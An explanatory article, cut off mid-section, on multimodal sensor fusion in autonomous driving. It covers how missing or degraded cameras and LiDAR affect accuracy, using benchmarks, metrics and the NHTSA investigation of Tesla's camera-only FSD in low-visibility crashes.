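# Missing Sensors in Multimodal Perception, and Scene Completion as a Remedy

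## How machines combine several sensors into one picture of a scene

Most self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones carry more than one kind of sensor. Multimodal perception is the part of their software that combines the sensors' output into a single description of the scene: which objects are nearby, where they are, how fast they are moving, and which space is free. Each kind of sensor data, such as camera images or laser measurements, is called a modality, and combining modalities is called fusion.

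Engineers combine sensors because every sensor has weaknesses and can break. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, lists calibration drift, growing biases and occasional complete dropout as ordinary problems for a sensor in use. A machine that loses a sensor can try to manage with the ones that remain, or it can use them to infer what the lost one would have shown. The second approach is scene completion in the broad sense.

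### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that reaches it from each direction. This makes it the best sensor for telling a police car from a taxi, but it is poor at measuring distance. In the simplest model of a camera, a point at a distance X to the side and Z ahead appears in the image at x = f·X/Z, where f is the focal length. Doubling both X and Z leaves x unchanged, so a toy car close by and a real car further away can produce identical images. Software can estimate depth from context, but *Learning-Based Sensor Fusion for 3D Scene Understanding in ADAS and AD* (Mustajbasic, 2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed, since the image does not record depth. Darkness, direct sun, bad weather and fast motion also degrade the image.

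LiDAR, a laser scanner, measures distance directly. It sends out pulses of light and times their echoes. The distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, so the echo from a wall 30 metres away arrives after about 200 nanoseconds. The scanner produces a point cloud, a set of 3D positions that are often accurate to a few centimetres. It works at night because it supplies its own light. Its points are sparse, though, and become sparser with distance. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical range at 50 to 150 metres. Thin objects such as bicycles may return only a few points, and bad weather interferes with the beam.

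Radar does something similar with radio waves. It reaches further (200 to 300 metres, by the same account), copes better with fog, rain and snow, and measures an object's speed directly from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes. But its returns are even sparser than LiDAR's and less precise in position. Signals that bounce off several surfaces on the way back can also produce ghost targets, which are detections of objects that are not there.

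Depth cameras are mostly useful for indoor robots. They attach a distance to every pixel of a colour image, usually by projecting infrared light and analysing what comes back. Gammelli and colleagues give most consumer models a useful range of 0.5 to 5 metres, with errors that grow with the square of the distance, from millimetres at one metre to several centimetres at five. The cameras fail on glass and mirrors, so even one that is working perfectly can return no depth for a glass door. Dark materials also leave holes in the depth map, and sunlight overwhelms the infrared signal.

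Fusion is worthwhile because these weaknesses mostly fall in different places. In the simplest case, the gain can be calculated. Suppose two sensors measure the same distance with independent errors, one with a standard deviation of 1 metre and the other of 2 metres. The best combined estimate gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and its standard deviation is about 0.89 metres, better than either sensor alone. If the weaker sensor stops, its term drops out of the formula and the standard deviation returns to 1 metre. Classical fusion therefore handles a lost sensor predictably, provided each sensor's errors are described correctly. Most current driving systems instead fuse with neural networks, which handle a lost sensor much less predictably.

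### From raw data to a shared grid

A system can merge sensor data at three stages. Early fusion combines raw measurements, for example by giving each LiDAR point the colour of the camera pixel it falls on. This keeps the most detail but needs near-perfect alignment between sensors, since an error of one degree shifts a point 100 metres away by 1.7 metres. Middle fusion passes each sensor's data through its own neural network and merges the resulting features, which are numerical summaries of the data. Late fusion merges finished results, such as each sensor's list of detected objects.

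The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) describes late fusion as robust to partial sensor failure, which makes sense because one sensor's list of detections can be missing without spoiling the other's. But Gammelli and colleagues point out that once a detector has produced its set of boxes, there is little chance of recovering the evidence it discarded. They recommend middle fusion within a single vehicle, and most of the systems discussed later use it.

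*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022), for example, combines data from cameras and LiDAR. Its name refers to the bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid of the ground around the vehicle.

First, a separate neural network for each sensor, called an encoder, turns the raw data into features. The image encoder takes six camera pictures, each scaled down to 256 by 704 pixels, and reduces each to a map of 32 by 88 feature vectors. The LiDAR encoder sorts the point cloud into small cubes, or voxels, and computes features for them.

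Next, both sets of features have to move into the grid. For LiDAR this is easy, because every point already has a 3D position and the model only has to flatten the height. For cameras it is the hard part. Each image feature belongs to a ray leaving the lens, and the model does not have the distance along that ray. So it predicts probabilities for 118 candidate distances between 1 and 60 metres, and places a copy of the feature at each one, scaled by its probability. If the network assigns 70% to a distance of 20 metres and 30% to 35 metres, the cell at 20 metres receives the feature at 70% strength and the cell at 35 metres receives the rest. Six cameras produce about two million such copies per moment. The model then pools all the copies that land in the same cell, perhaps 40 centimetres on a side. (This pooling used to take more than 500 milliseconds, far too slow for a moving car. A good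 part of the paper is about getting it down to 12.)

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, describe a second family of models, which do not estimate depth explicitly. These models work in the opposite direction, starting from a set of queries that each represent a possible object or place in the scene, then gathering the image features relevant to each query.

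In the third step, the model fuses the LiDAR and camera grids. Both now cover the same ground, so it stacks them cell by cell. They will not line up exactly, because some of the depth estimates are wrong. A few convolutional layers, which mix each cell with its neighbours, compensate for small offsets.

Earlier methods attached camera features to LiDAR points instead of placing both sensors' features on a shared grid. Liu and colleagues calculate that with a typical 32-beam scanner, fewer than 5% of the camera features match a LiDAR point, and the model discards the rest. If the LiDAR stops, these methods have no points to attach camera features to, whereas a shared grid at least keeps the camera features.

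The last step turns the fused grid into 3D boxes that a planner can use. BEVFusion's detection head, a small network at the end of the pipeline, produces a heatmap whose peaks mark the centres of objects, and estimates each object's size, heading and velocity. Together these give a box around each car or pedestrian.

The main alternative to boxes is an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the vehicle into voxels and estimates for each one whether something fills it. Mustajbasic notes that the grid assumes nothing about what objects exist or what shape they have, which helps with roadside debris and articulated trailers. It takes a lot of computation, since halving the edge of each voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight.

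If the model also names the class of thing in each voxel, the task is semantic occupancy prediction. *M2-Occ* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual camera pipeline for it, which differs from the one above in its last step. The model encodes the images, lifts the features into a 3D volume, and uses an occupancy head to label every voxel. The labels extend to space that no sensor observed, such as the far side of a parked van, so the task overlaps with semantic scene completion, which predicts the whole labelled scene from a partial view.

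### The nuScenes dataset

Most experiments in this field use nuScenes, a collection of driving data that the company nuTonomy released in full in 2019. Caesar and colleagues drove two small electric cars around Boston and Singapore and selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, favouring busy junctions, construction sites, unusual manoeuvres and rare objects. Each car carried six cameras, one 32-beam LiDAR with a range of up to 70 metres, and five radars with a range of up to 250 metres. Human annotators marked the surrounding objects with 3D boxes at half-second intervals in each scene. The official split has 700 training scenes, 150 validation scenes and 150 test scenes, which contain 28,130, 6,019 and 6,008 annotated moments respectively, according to *Multi-Sem Fusion* (2022).

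How much of the view is lost when a camera fails depends on how the cameras are arranged. The front and side cameras each cover 70 degrees and point 55 degrees apart, so neighbours overlap by 15 degrees. If the front camera fails, its neighbours still cover 15 degrees at each edge of its view, which leaves 40 degrees straight ahead with no image. The rear camera covers 110 degrees, and losing it leaves a wider gap.

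Two features of the dataset affect any result based on it. About 12% of the annotated moments come from night driving and 19% from rain, so the harder conditions are a minority. The annotators marked an object only if at least one LiDAR or radar point fell on it, so the annotations leave out anything that only the cameras picked up.

### Four scores

Researchers score detection boxes with mAP and NDS, and voxels with IoU and mIoU. Higher is better for all four, and papers usually report them as percentages.

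Mean average precision (mAP) combines precision, the share of the model's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting less confident detections raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is roughly the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. The nuScenes benchmark counts a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre on the ground plane. It computes AP at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres for each of ten object classes, and mAP is the average of these forty values.

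A detector can find the right objects and still get their speed or heading wrong, so the benchmark also has the nuScenes detection score (NDS). It takes the model's average errors in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes (whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing, for instance), caps each at 1, and subtracts it from 1 to get five quality marks. Then:

NDS = (5 × mAP + the sum of the five marks) / 10

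Two detectors from the original paper show the difference this makes. PointPillars, which uses LiDAR, had an mAP of 30.5%, and MonoDIS, which uses single camera images, had 30.4%. The five marks add up to 3.00 for PointPillars, which gives an NDS of 45.3%, and to 2.32 for MonoDIS, which gives 38.4%. The largest single reason for the gap is velocity, where MonoDIS's average error of 1.55 metres per second exceeds the cap and scores zero. The two mAPs are almost equal even though PointPillars was far better on cars (68.4% AP against 47.8%) and far worse on bicycles (1.1% against 24.5%).

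Intersection over union (IoU) compares two sets of voxels, those that are really occupied and those that the model marked as occupied. It is the number of voxels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Take a row of eight:

| Voxel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | free | car | car | car | pedestrian | free | free | free |
| Prediction | free | free | car | car | car | pedestrian | free | free |

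Voxels 2 to 5 are actually occupied, and the model marked 3 to 6. Three voxels are in both sets and five are in at least one, so the IoU is 3/5, or 60%. IoU ignores the three voxels that are free in both rows. Most of any street scene is air, so a model that predicted only air would score well if these voxels counted.

Mean IoU (mIoU) repeats the calculation for each class and averages the results. For "car", the true voxels are 2 to 4 and the predicted voxels are 3 to 5, which gives 2/4. For "pedestrian", the true and predicted voxels do not overlap, which gives 0. The mIoU is therefore 25%. The prediction is decent as geometry but poor at showing where each class is, even though it misplaced the pedestrian by only one voxel.

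Liu and colleagues compared versions of BEVFusion that use LiDAR, cameras or both, which shows how much a second sensor adds. They calculated mIoU for a map of the ground (drivable area, crossings, lane dividers and so on), which uses flat cells instead of voxels.

| Input | mAP | NDS | Map mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 57.6 | 64.9 | 48.6 |
| Cameras only | 33.3 | 40.2 | 56.6 |
| Both | 66.4 | 69.5 | 62.7 |

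LiDAR is much better than cameras at finding objects, cameras are better at reading the road surface, and combining the two beats either one alone at both tasks. In the same paper, a LiDAR-only detector falls from 62.8 mAP by day to 35.4 at night, although darkness should hardly affect a laser. The night scenes are few and probably contain a different mix of objects, so a drop like this is weak evidence about the sensor itself.

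### When one input goes silent

The models in the table had all the inputs their designers planned for, but a vehicle on the road may not. Lin and colleagues observe that camera-based occupancy models generally assume every camera is working, synchronised and calibrated, and they found that losing a single important view badly degrades representative models. Xie and colleagues describe a commercial case, in which a manufacturer trains a model on cameras and LiDAR and then installs it in cars that have only one of them. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that, when labelling 3D scenes, fusing a corrupted modality can give worse results than relying on one sound sensor.

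In a pipeline like BEVFusion, the fusion layers take a stack of camera and LiDAR features, and they were trained on examples with real data from both sensors. When one sensor fails, its part of the stack still has to be filled with something, even if only zeros. How much of the pipeline's output is still usable then, and can inference from the working sensors fill the gap well enough for a machine to act on the result?

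## What it means for a sensor to be missing

*Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality*, a survey of 354 papers by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), defines a sample as complete if it contains every modality the model expects, and as having a missing modality if it lacks one or more. This definition works for a hospital record, but for a moving machine it also needs a time, because a picture taken ten seconds ago no longer describes the road. So a sensor is missing at a given moment if nothing it measured at that moment reaches the model.

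### Absence, corruption, occlusion and range

When a sensor's data is corrupted, a fresh measurement still arrives, but fog, glare, dirt or a fault has degraded it. Discarding the measurement usually loses some information, but trusting it fully can do more harm. *Perception Beyond the Visible* reports that failed sensors and calibration drift lower the scores of leading LiDAR-camera systems by 5 to 16 points on a 100-point measure of how well a model labels both the objects and the background in a 3D scene.

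With occlusion, the sensor works but something blocks its line of sight. If a parked van hides a child, a LiDAR correctly measures the side of the van. Adding sensors to the same car has limited benefit because they all look from nearly the same place, so the van blocks most of them at once. When a LiDAR fails, the cameras still cover the space it was scanning, but no sensor on the car covers the space behind the van.

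The lack of an echo is poor evidence that a direction is clear. A scanner with a range of 70 metres gets no echo from a car at 100 metres, just as it gets none from open sky. It also often gets none from a surface that absorbs or deflects the pulse.

Real failures are less tidy than these definitions. A camera pointing into a low sun keeps sending images on schedule, but part of each image is saturated, meaning that its pixels stay at their maximum value whether or not there is, say, a truck there. The camera is effectively missing for that part of the view and works for the rest. It therefore makes more sense to ask which regions a sensor is measuring than whether it is on.

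*Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counts visibility as reduced only if the vehicle cannot correct the problem itself. Wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure compensation with some of the light that shines into a lens. Low sun counts if, after the camera has adjusted, it still prevents the software from classifying objects or the path ahead.

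A missing sensor is a different problem from missing pixels, such as the hole a glass door can leave in a depth camera's map while the camera is still working. A hole is better than a wrong distance, because it at least shows where data is missing. If infrared light passes through the glass and reflects off the wall behind it, the camera returns a plausible distance to the wall instead of the door, and nothing in the data marks it as wrong.

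The hardest case is a frozen frame, where a camera's software hangs and keeps sending its last image. The data arrive on time, and the picture is sharp and well exposed. But nothing the camera measured at that moment reaches the model, so by the definition above the camera is missing. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second, so after half a second the frozen picture shows a stationary obstacle about 7 metres further away than it is. Wu and colleagues describe a technique called Frame-Repeat that deliberately fills gaps in a video stream with earlier frames. It is used there to recognise people's expressions, where a face half a second ago is a fair guide to the face now.

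### One view or a whole modality, in training or in use

How much a lost sensor matters depends partly on what else covers the same space. If the front camera fails on a nuScenes car, the result is a missing view, but the LiDAR still measures distances there. If the computer that processes all six cameras crashes, the result is a missing modality. The car loses colour and texture in every direction but keeps the LiDAR's geometry all the way round. A missing view is more serious on a car that has only cameras, because no other kind of sensor covers the gap.

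Sensor data can also be missing before deployment. Wu and colleagues list cost, privacy and data loss among the causes. Many examples come from medicine, because a hospital cannot run every scan on every patient. In driving, the data is usually complete in training but incomplete in use, because something broke or because the car on sale has fewer sensors than were used in training.

The available remedies depend on whether a sensor is missing in training or in use. One way to fill a gap in a training set is to borrow the missing modality from another sample with the same label. Wu and colleagues point out that this cannot work in use, because the label is what the model must predict. If a sensor never appeared in training alongside the others, the model could not learn how its data relate to theirs, so it has little basis for inferring that sensor's missing data in use.

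### Whether anything signals the loss

Extreme temperature cycles on Mars disabled the inclinometer, which measures tilt, on NASA's Ingenuity helicopter. Engineers sent up a software patch that changed how the navigation algorithms started. This is about the easiest kind of sensor failure to handle, because the engineers knew which instrument had failed, the loss was stable, and they had time to work around it.

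A car's software has to determine within a fraction of a second whether each sensor is live. In the simplest arrangement, each sensor has a flag that reads 1 when the sensor is live and 0 otherwise, and the model receives the flags along with the data. A loss is announced if the flag reads 0. If the flag stays at 1, the loss is unnoticed, and the model processes whatever fills the gap as if it were a measurement.

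The two-sensor calculation from the previous section, with its weights of 0.8 and 0.2, shows how much it matters whether a failure is detected. Suppose the true distance to an obstacle is 30 metres, and the weaker sensor fails and outputs zero. If the software detects the failure, it drops that sensor and estimates 30 metres, give or take 1. If it does not, it estimates 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 = 24 metres. If the better sensor fails undetected instead, the estimate is 6 metres. Both errors are far larger than the system's stated uncertainty, and the software could easily have avoided them by dropping the failed sensor if it had detected the failure.

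The distinction between announced and unnoticed loss matters more than the others because a system needs something to trigger its response, whether it switches to a model built for fewer sensors, reconstructs the lost data or slows the car down. Wu and colleagues note that filling the gap with zeros or random values is a common baseline in research. A network trained on many examples with one input set to zeros may learn to recognise zeros as a sign of absence, without any flag. This would not help it detect a frozen frame or an image of fog, because neither is made of zeros.

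The easiest way to check for a failed sensor is to see whether its messages arrive on time with new timestamps. This catches an unplugged cable, but it misses a frozen camera if the software puts a fresh timestamp on each old image. Comparing consecutive images will catch a frozen camera, because random noise in the chip means that two real exposures are almost never identical.

Checks on content go further by counting saturated pixels, measuring contrast, or comparing the number of LiDAR echoes with the usual number. They can also use a classifier trained on labelled examples of fog, glare and dirt. These checks take little compute and work on a single sensor, but their usefulness depends on which conditions their designers anticipated.

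A third approach compares sensors with one another. If the LiDAR features show a wall where the camera features show open road, one of them is wrong. *Perception Beyond the Visible* describes a system that uses this kind of disagreement to measure unreliability and gives suspect camera features less weight. With only two sensors, disagreement alone does not identify the faulty one, so the designer has to assume which is more likely to fail. A camera-only car has less to compare, mostly the overlapping views of neighbouring cameras and recent frames.

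All of these checks involve a threshold. A check that runs ten times a second and wrongly reports a failure once in 10,000 runs produces 3.6 false alarms per hour of driving. If each one makes the car brake or sound a chime, drivers will hate it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the system then misses some real failures and detects others later. At 108 km/h, the car travels 30 metres during each second of delay.

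### Failures that depend on the scene

Some sensor failures are unrelated to what is in front of the car, such as when a connector works loose, a program crashes, or a network drops a packet. Statisticians call data lost this way "missing completely at random", because the probability of losing it is the same whatever the scene contains. Other failures happen because of the scene. Fog and glare degrade a camera in certain weather and at certain times of day, and a collision can break the front camera just when there is something in front of it.

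Researchers usually simulate missing sensors by deleting a sensor's input at random from recorded driving data. This is a fair test of faults like a loose connector, which can happen in any weather, but a poor test of failures caused by fog. Suppose a car without its cameras finds 90% of nearby objects in clear weather and 50% in fog, which also interferes with its LiDAR, and that 5% of its driving is in fog. If the test hides the cameras at random, the average score is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88%. But if fog causes most real camera failures, so that 80% of them happen in fog, the average over real failures is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58%. The model and the missing sensor are the same in both cases, and the scores differ only because the cameras are missing at different times.

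Tests that use random deletion are easier than real conditions in other ways. Random deletion removes one sensor and leaves the others intact, while bad weather tends to degrade several at once. It is also sudden, so a model with some memory can rely on clean frames from just before the deletion, whereas fog may have been getting thicker for a minute. The recordings also come from cars whose sensors were working well enough to record, so the worst conditions are likely to be rare in the data.

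The same problem affects crash statistics. In a 2026 letter about Tesla, Senator Markey's office noted that a crash severe enough to destroy a car's telematics, the equipment that sends data back to the manufacturer, produces no automatic report. The worst crashes may therefore be the most likely to go uncounted.

### The NHTSA investigation of Tesla

The best-documented case of an unnoticed loss on public roads involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that, despite its name, a driver must supervise at all times. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Tesla removed the front radar from its cars in May 2021, reportedly against the advice of some of its engineers. FSD has relied on cameras alone since then. In the terms used above, radar became a missing modality by design, and everyone involved knew it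 was gone.

As it moved away from radar in mid-2021, Tesla needed a way to tell when its cameras had poor visibility. It developed a degradation detection system to do this and warn the driver, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles, after identifying four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, in November 2023, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla submitted its report in June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection system the next day.

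On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes this as a step the agency must take before it can seek a recall. By then the count had reached nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. The number of vehicles had grown to 3,203,754 because the analysis also covers 2025 and 2026 models.

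NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the evaluation, reports that in the crashes reviewed so far, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the impact, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The agency defines the alleged defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". In terms of the definitions above, the cameras were delivering corrupted images, and the alleged defect is mainly that the software did not recognize this or warn the driver in time.

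Tesla's position rests on two improvements, the first of which is the update it began in June 2024. The company's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had the cars been running it. This is a weak defence, since the update would apparently have made no difference to the other six, and "affected" could mean anything from an earlier warning to no crash at all. NHTSA also lacked information on when Tesla had released the update and which cars had it. When it opened its engineering analysis, the agency extended its concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated", and added six more recent incidents for study.

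The second improvement, which Tesla calls direct photon counting, feeds the driving software raw light readings from the camera chip instead of a processed picture. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company described it as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The claim has some merit, because processing an image for human eyes compresses the range of brightness, and detail near the sun can vanish at that stage even though the chip recorded it. But raw readings cannot restore what the chip never captured, either because the pixels were saturated or because fog and dust scattered the light before it arrived. The claim also covers only glare, which is just one of the conditions in these crashes.

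On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, many of which cover the detection problems described above. The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert and to disengage. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. For the software component that Tesla calls the Vision Failsafe, and for a newer version, it requested the threshold and the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and asked whether photon counting had led the company to change that threshold. It also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether misses had risen as a result.

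In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and any safety testing behind the change. It also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each was accurate. These questions matter for detection because the driver is the last check in the system, and the agency noted that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

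The request that drew most of the press attention concerned "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had earlier given to NHTSA. The agency now wanted the emails, tests and data behind it, because the document appeared relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek argues that the document almost certainly shows that radar catches situations that cameras miss. That may be right, but the contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence for the claim.

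Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the company asked for more time on eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash, and the agency extended their deadline to 23 September. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, which covers Tesla's dealings with regulators into October 2026, lists no decision in the case after the March upgrade.

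## How much accuracy is lost when a sensor is absent, and why

To measure how much accuracy is lost when a sensor is absent, researchers score a model twice on the same recorded data, once with all its inputs and once with one sensor's data deleted. Detectors that combine cameras and LiDAR usually lose less than a fifth of their mAP when every camera is missing, but can lose all of it when the LiDAR is missing.

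### Detectors with one sensor left

Xie and colleagues tested two camera-LiDAR detectors, BEVFusion and TransFusion, that had been trained normally on both sensors. They simulated the loss of the cameras by setting every pixel to zero. BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5 to 62.5, and TransFusion's from 64.5 to 57.6. Without the LiDAR, the scores were 7.9 and 3.4, losses of 89% and 95%.

Those percentages come from a test of partial LiDAR failure. The researchers kept the points in a 90-degree wedge in front of the car and deleted the rest, because when they deleted every point, none of the models worked and NDS fell to zero.

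In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested seven standard fusion detectors with all the data from one sensor type removed. The detectors scored between 66.8 and 70.9 mAP with both sensors, between 56.2 and 62.4 with all six cameras blacked out, and 0.0 or 0.1 without any LiDAR points. A camera-only detector in the same paper scored 32.6, so the images alone hold enough information to find a fair number of objects, but the fusion detectors found almost nothing when they had only those images.

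Some detectors lose much less accuracy because their training occasionally removes all of one sensor's data, a method called modality dropout. One of them, CMT, still reached 37.8 mAP without LiDAR in the same tests. Another, *MambaFusion* (2026), keeps 67% of its mAP without LiDAR and 85% without cameras.

### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line these results up and declare a winner. But "LiDAR failure" means different things in different papers, and the choice matters a great deal. Here is BEVFusion under four versions of it:

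| What the testers left of the LiDAR | Source | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Zhang and colleagues | 66.9 | 0.0 |
| Points within 45° of straight ahead | Xie and colleagues | 68.5 | 7.9 |
| Points within 60° of straight ahead | Zhang and colleagues | 66.9 | 20.2 |
| 4 of the 32 beams, all the way round | Zhang and colleagues | 66.9 | 41.2 |

The two teams used separately trained copies of the detector, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Still, most of the spread must come from differences in what the testers deleted.

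The measured loss also depends on the score used. In the wedge test, BEVFusion lost 89% of its mAP but only 53% of its NDS, which fell from 71.4 to 33.4. Half of NDS comes from quality measures that the benchmark computes only on the objects the detector found, so a detector that finds very few objects but places them reasonably well can keep a respectable NDS. A claim that a model "retains 47% of its performance" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the score.

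*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests six detectors and four models that draw maps of lanes and road edges, under 16 types of corruption at three levels of severity. It gives each model a resilience score, which is its average score under corruption divided by its score on clean data. Detectors are scored by NDS, and on this measure BEVFusion's resilience is 55% and CMT's is 67%. Because these figures are averages, they don't show how much accuracy a model loses under each type of corruption.

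BEVFusion's 55% is not comparable with the 11% of mAP that it kept in the wedge test, because the benchmark averages over light fog, blurred images, slight misalignment and many other conditions, and never removes the LiDAR entirely. Its harshest setting for missing beams drops 20 of the 32. The most useful finding is that crashed cameras and incomplete LiDAR echoes have little effect on detectors separately but do substantial damage together.

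Dividing by the clean score also favors models with lower clean scores. Among the map models, MapTR keeps 56% of a clean mAP of 62.5, and HIMap keeps 50% of 74.3. MapTR therefore has the higher resilience, but HIMap has the higher average mAP under corruption, about 37 against MapTR's 35.

McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning*, proposed a partial remedy, which is to report a model's average performance over all the sensor combinations it might face, as well as its worst case. This is easy with two modalities but hard with many. *Co-Learning for Missing Arbitrary Modalities in Multi-modal Classification* (2026) includes a dataset with 19 sensor modalities, which can be present in 524,287 combinations, and reports averages over three levels of missingness instead of testing each combination. Its methods lose only 0.3 or 0.4 points of F1 (a score that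 combines precision and recall) when one sensor is missing, and performance barely changes until five are gone. With 18 sensors left, much of what the lost one measured is probably still available, whereas a car that loses its only LiDAR has no such redundancy.

### Losing one of four inputs

In semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image, the losses can be uneven when there are more than two modalities. *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (Liao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on driving scenes from DELIVER, a simulated dataset. The models take colour images, depth maps, LiDAR and data from an event camera, which records changes of brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. The researchers used models trained on all four inputs, set some of the inputs to zero, and measured mIoU for all 15 possible combinations.

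| Model | All four inputs | No colour | No depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 66.3 | 51.0 | 22.9 |
| GeminiFusion | 66.9 | 54.9 | 16.2 |
| MAGIC | 66.1 | 58.4 | 42.8 |
| MAGIC++ | 67.3 | 58.3 | 41.2 |
| StitchFusion | 68.2 | 55.7 | 33.7 |

Removing the event data or the LiDAR changed no score by more than 0.1.

Every model in Liao and colleagues' table lost more accuracy without depth than without colour. CMNeXt lost 43 points without depth and about 15 without colour. Liao and colleagues conclude that CMNeXt relies too heavily on colour, because its loss without colour was the largest of the five models, but their results suggest that it relies even more on depth. The dataset, DELIVER, may be partly responsible. It includes simulated faults such as blurred or badly exposed images, jittering LiDAR and low-resolution event data, but no faults in the depth maps, so training on it does little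 to teach a model to work without depth.

Accuracy also drops disproportionately when only part of the data is missing. When the researchers zeroed a random quarter of the depth data, CMNeXt's score fell from 66.3 to 47.8, which is more than two-fifths of the drop caused by losing all of it.

Which model is most robust depends on how often sensors fail. If each input fails independently with probability *p*, a particular set of *k* failures among *n* inputs has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Weighting a model's result for each set of failures by that probability gives an expected score. At a failure rate of 20%, MAGIC++ leads StitchFusion by 59.2 to 58.0, but at 5%, StitchFusion leads by 65.8 to 65.5. Real failure rates are presumably much lower, so the expected score would depend almost entirely on accuracy with all sensors working and would barely reflect accuracy when one fails.

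The researchers also describe LiDAR and event data as relatively redundant, and suggest that car makers could save money by fitting only one of them. That doesn't follow from this test. Removing LiDAR won't reduce accuracy if it adds nothing that the other sensors lack, but it also won't if the model never learned to use it. Each of the five models scored below 3 mIoU on LiDAR alone, which fits both explanations. Telling them apart requires training a model on LiDAR alone and measuring its accuracy.

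### Separating lost information from a loss created by training

A fusion model can lose accuracy for two reasons when a sensor is absent. First, it loses the information that sensor provided. Without LiDAR, for example, it loses direct distance measurements, and no training method will make a camera measure distance as well. Second, the model may use its remaining sensors badly because it was always trained with all of them. Comparing its accuracy with and without the sensor shows only the combined loss. Measuring the accuracy of a model trained from the start on only the remaining sensors separates the two.

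Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, made this three-way comparison for models that combine text and images. For each setting they measured a model trained and tested on both, a model trained and tested on text alone, and a model trained on both but tested on text alone. The total loss then splits into two parts:

total loss = (both − text alone) + (text alone − trained on both, tested on text)

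The first bracket estimates the value of the missing information. The second, which the researchers call the unimodal robustness gap, is the part that training causes.

The experiments covered nine model designs on three datasets, for 27 settings in total. The designs range from simple fusion of a text network and an image network to BLIP-2, a vision-language model. The tasks are to detect hateful memes (Hateful Memes), judge whether a sentence agrees with a picture (SNLI-VE), and make a yes-or-no prediction from a chest X-ray and its report (IU-XRay). In all 27 settings, the model trained on both images and text but tested on text alone did worse than the model trained on text alone. The model that had both inputs did best in 26 settings and tied for first in the other.

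The total loss averaged 4.74 points of F1. Based on the published scores, about 1.4 points of this came from the missing image and the other 3.3, or about 70%, came from the joint training.

That average depends heavily on one dataset, SNLI-VE, which supplies more than two-thirds of the sum. The median unimodal robustness gap is 1.4 points. In 11 of the 27 settings the gap was under one point, and some of these gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs. On SNLI-VE, a model that fuses text and images by cross-attention, which uses the features of each modality to select what to take from the other, scored 86.6 with both inputs and 66.4 without the image. A text-only model scored 81.9, so 15.5 of the 20.3 points lost came from how the fusion model was trained.

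Cross-attention also produced the smallest total loss, 0.08 points, when the researchers built it on stronger pretrained networks and tested it on Hateful Memes. It tends to produce larger gaps than loosely coupled designs, but the design alone does not determine the size of the gap.

The basic pattern seems robust, since it also appeared on all three datasets when the researchers removed the text instead of the image from the cross-attention model. On a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, the jointly trained model answered 50.8% correctly with both inputs and 38.9% without images, while the text-only model answered 47.2% correctly.

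### What changes inside the model

Sui and colleagues examined the weights of networks to find out why a model trained on more data sources would process one of them worse. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that responds strongly to some directions in the input and weakly to others. Singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, ranks these directions by the strength of the response, and the top few describe what the layer mostly responds to.

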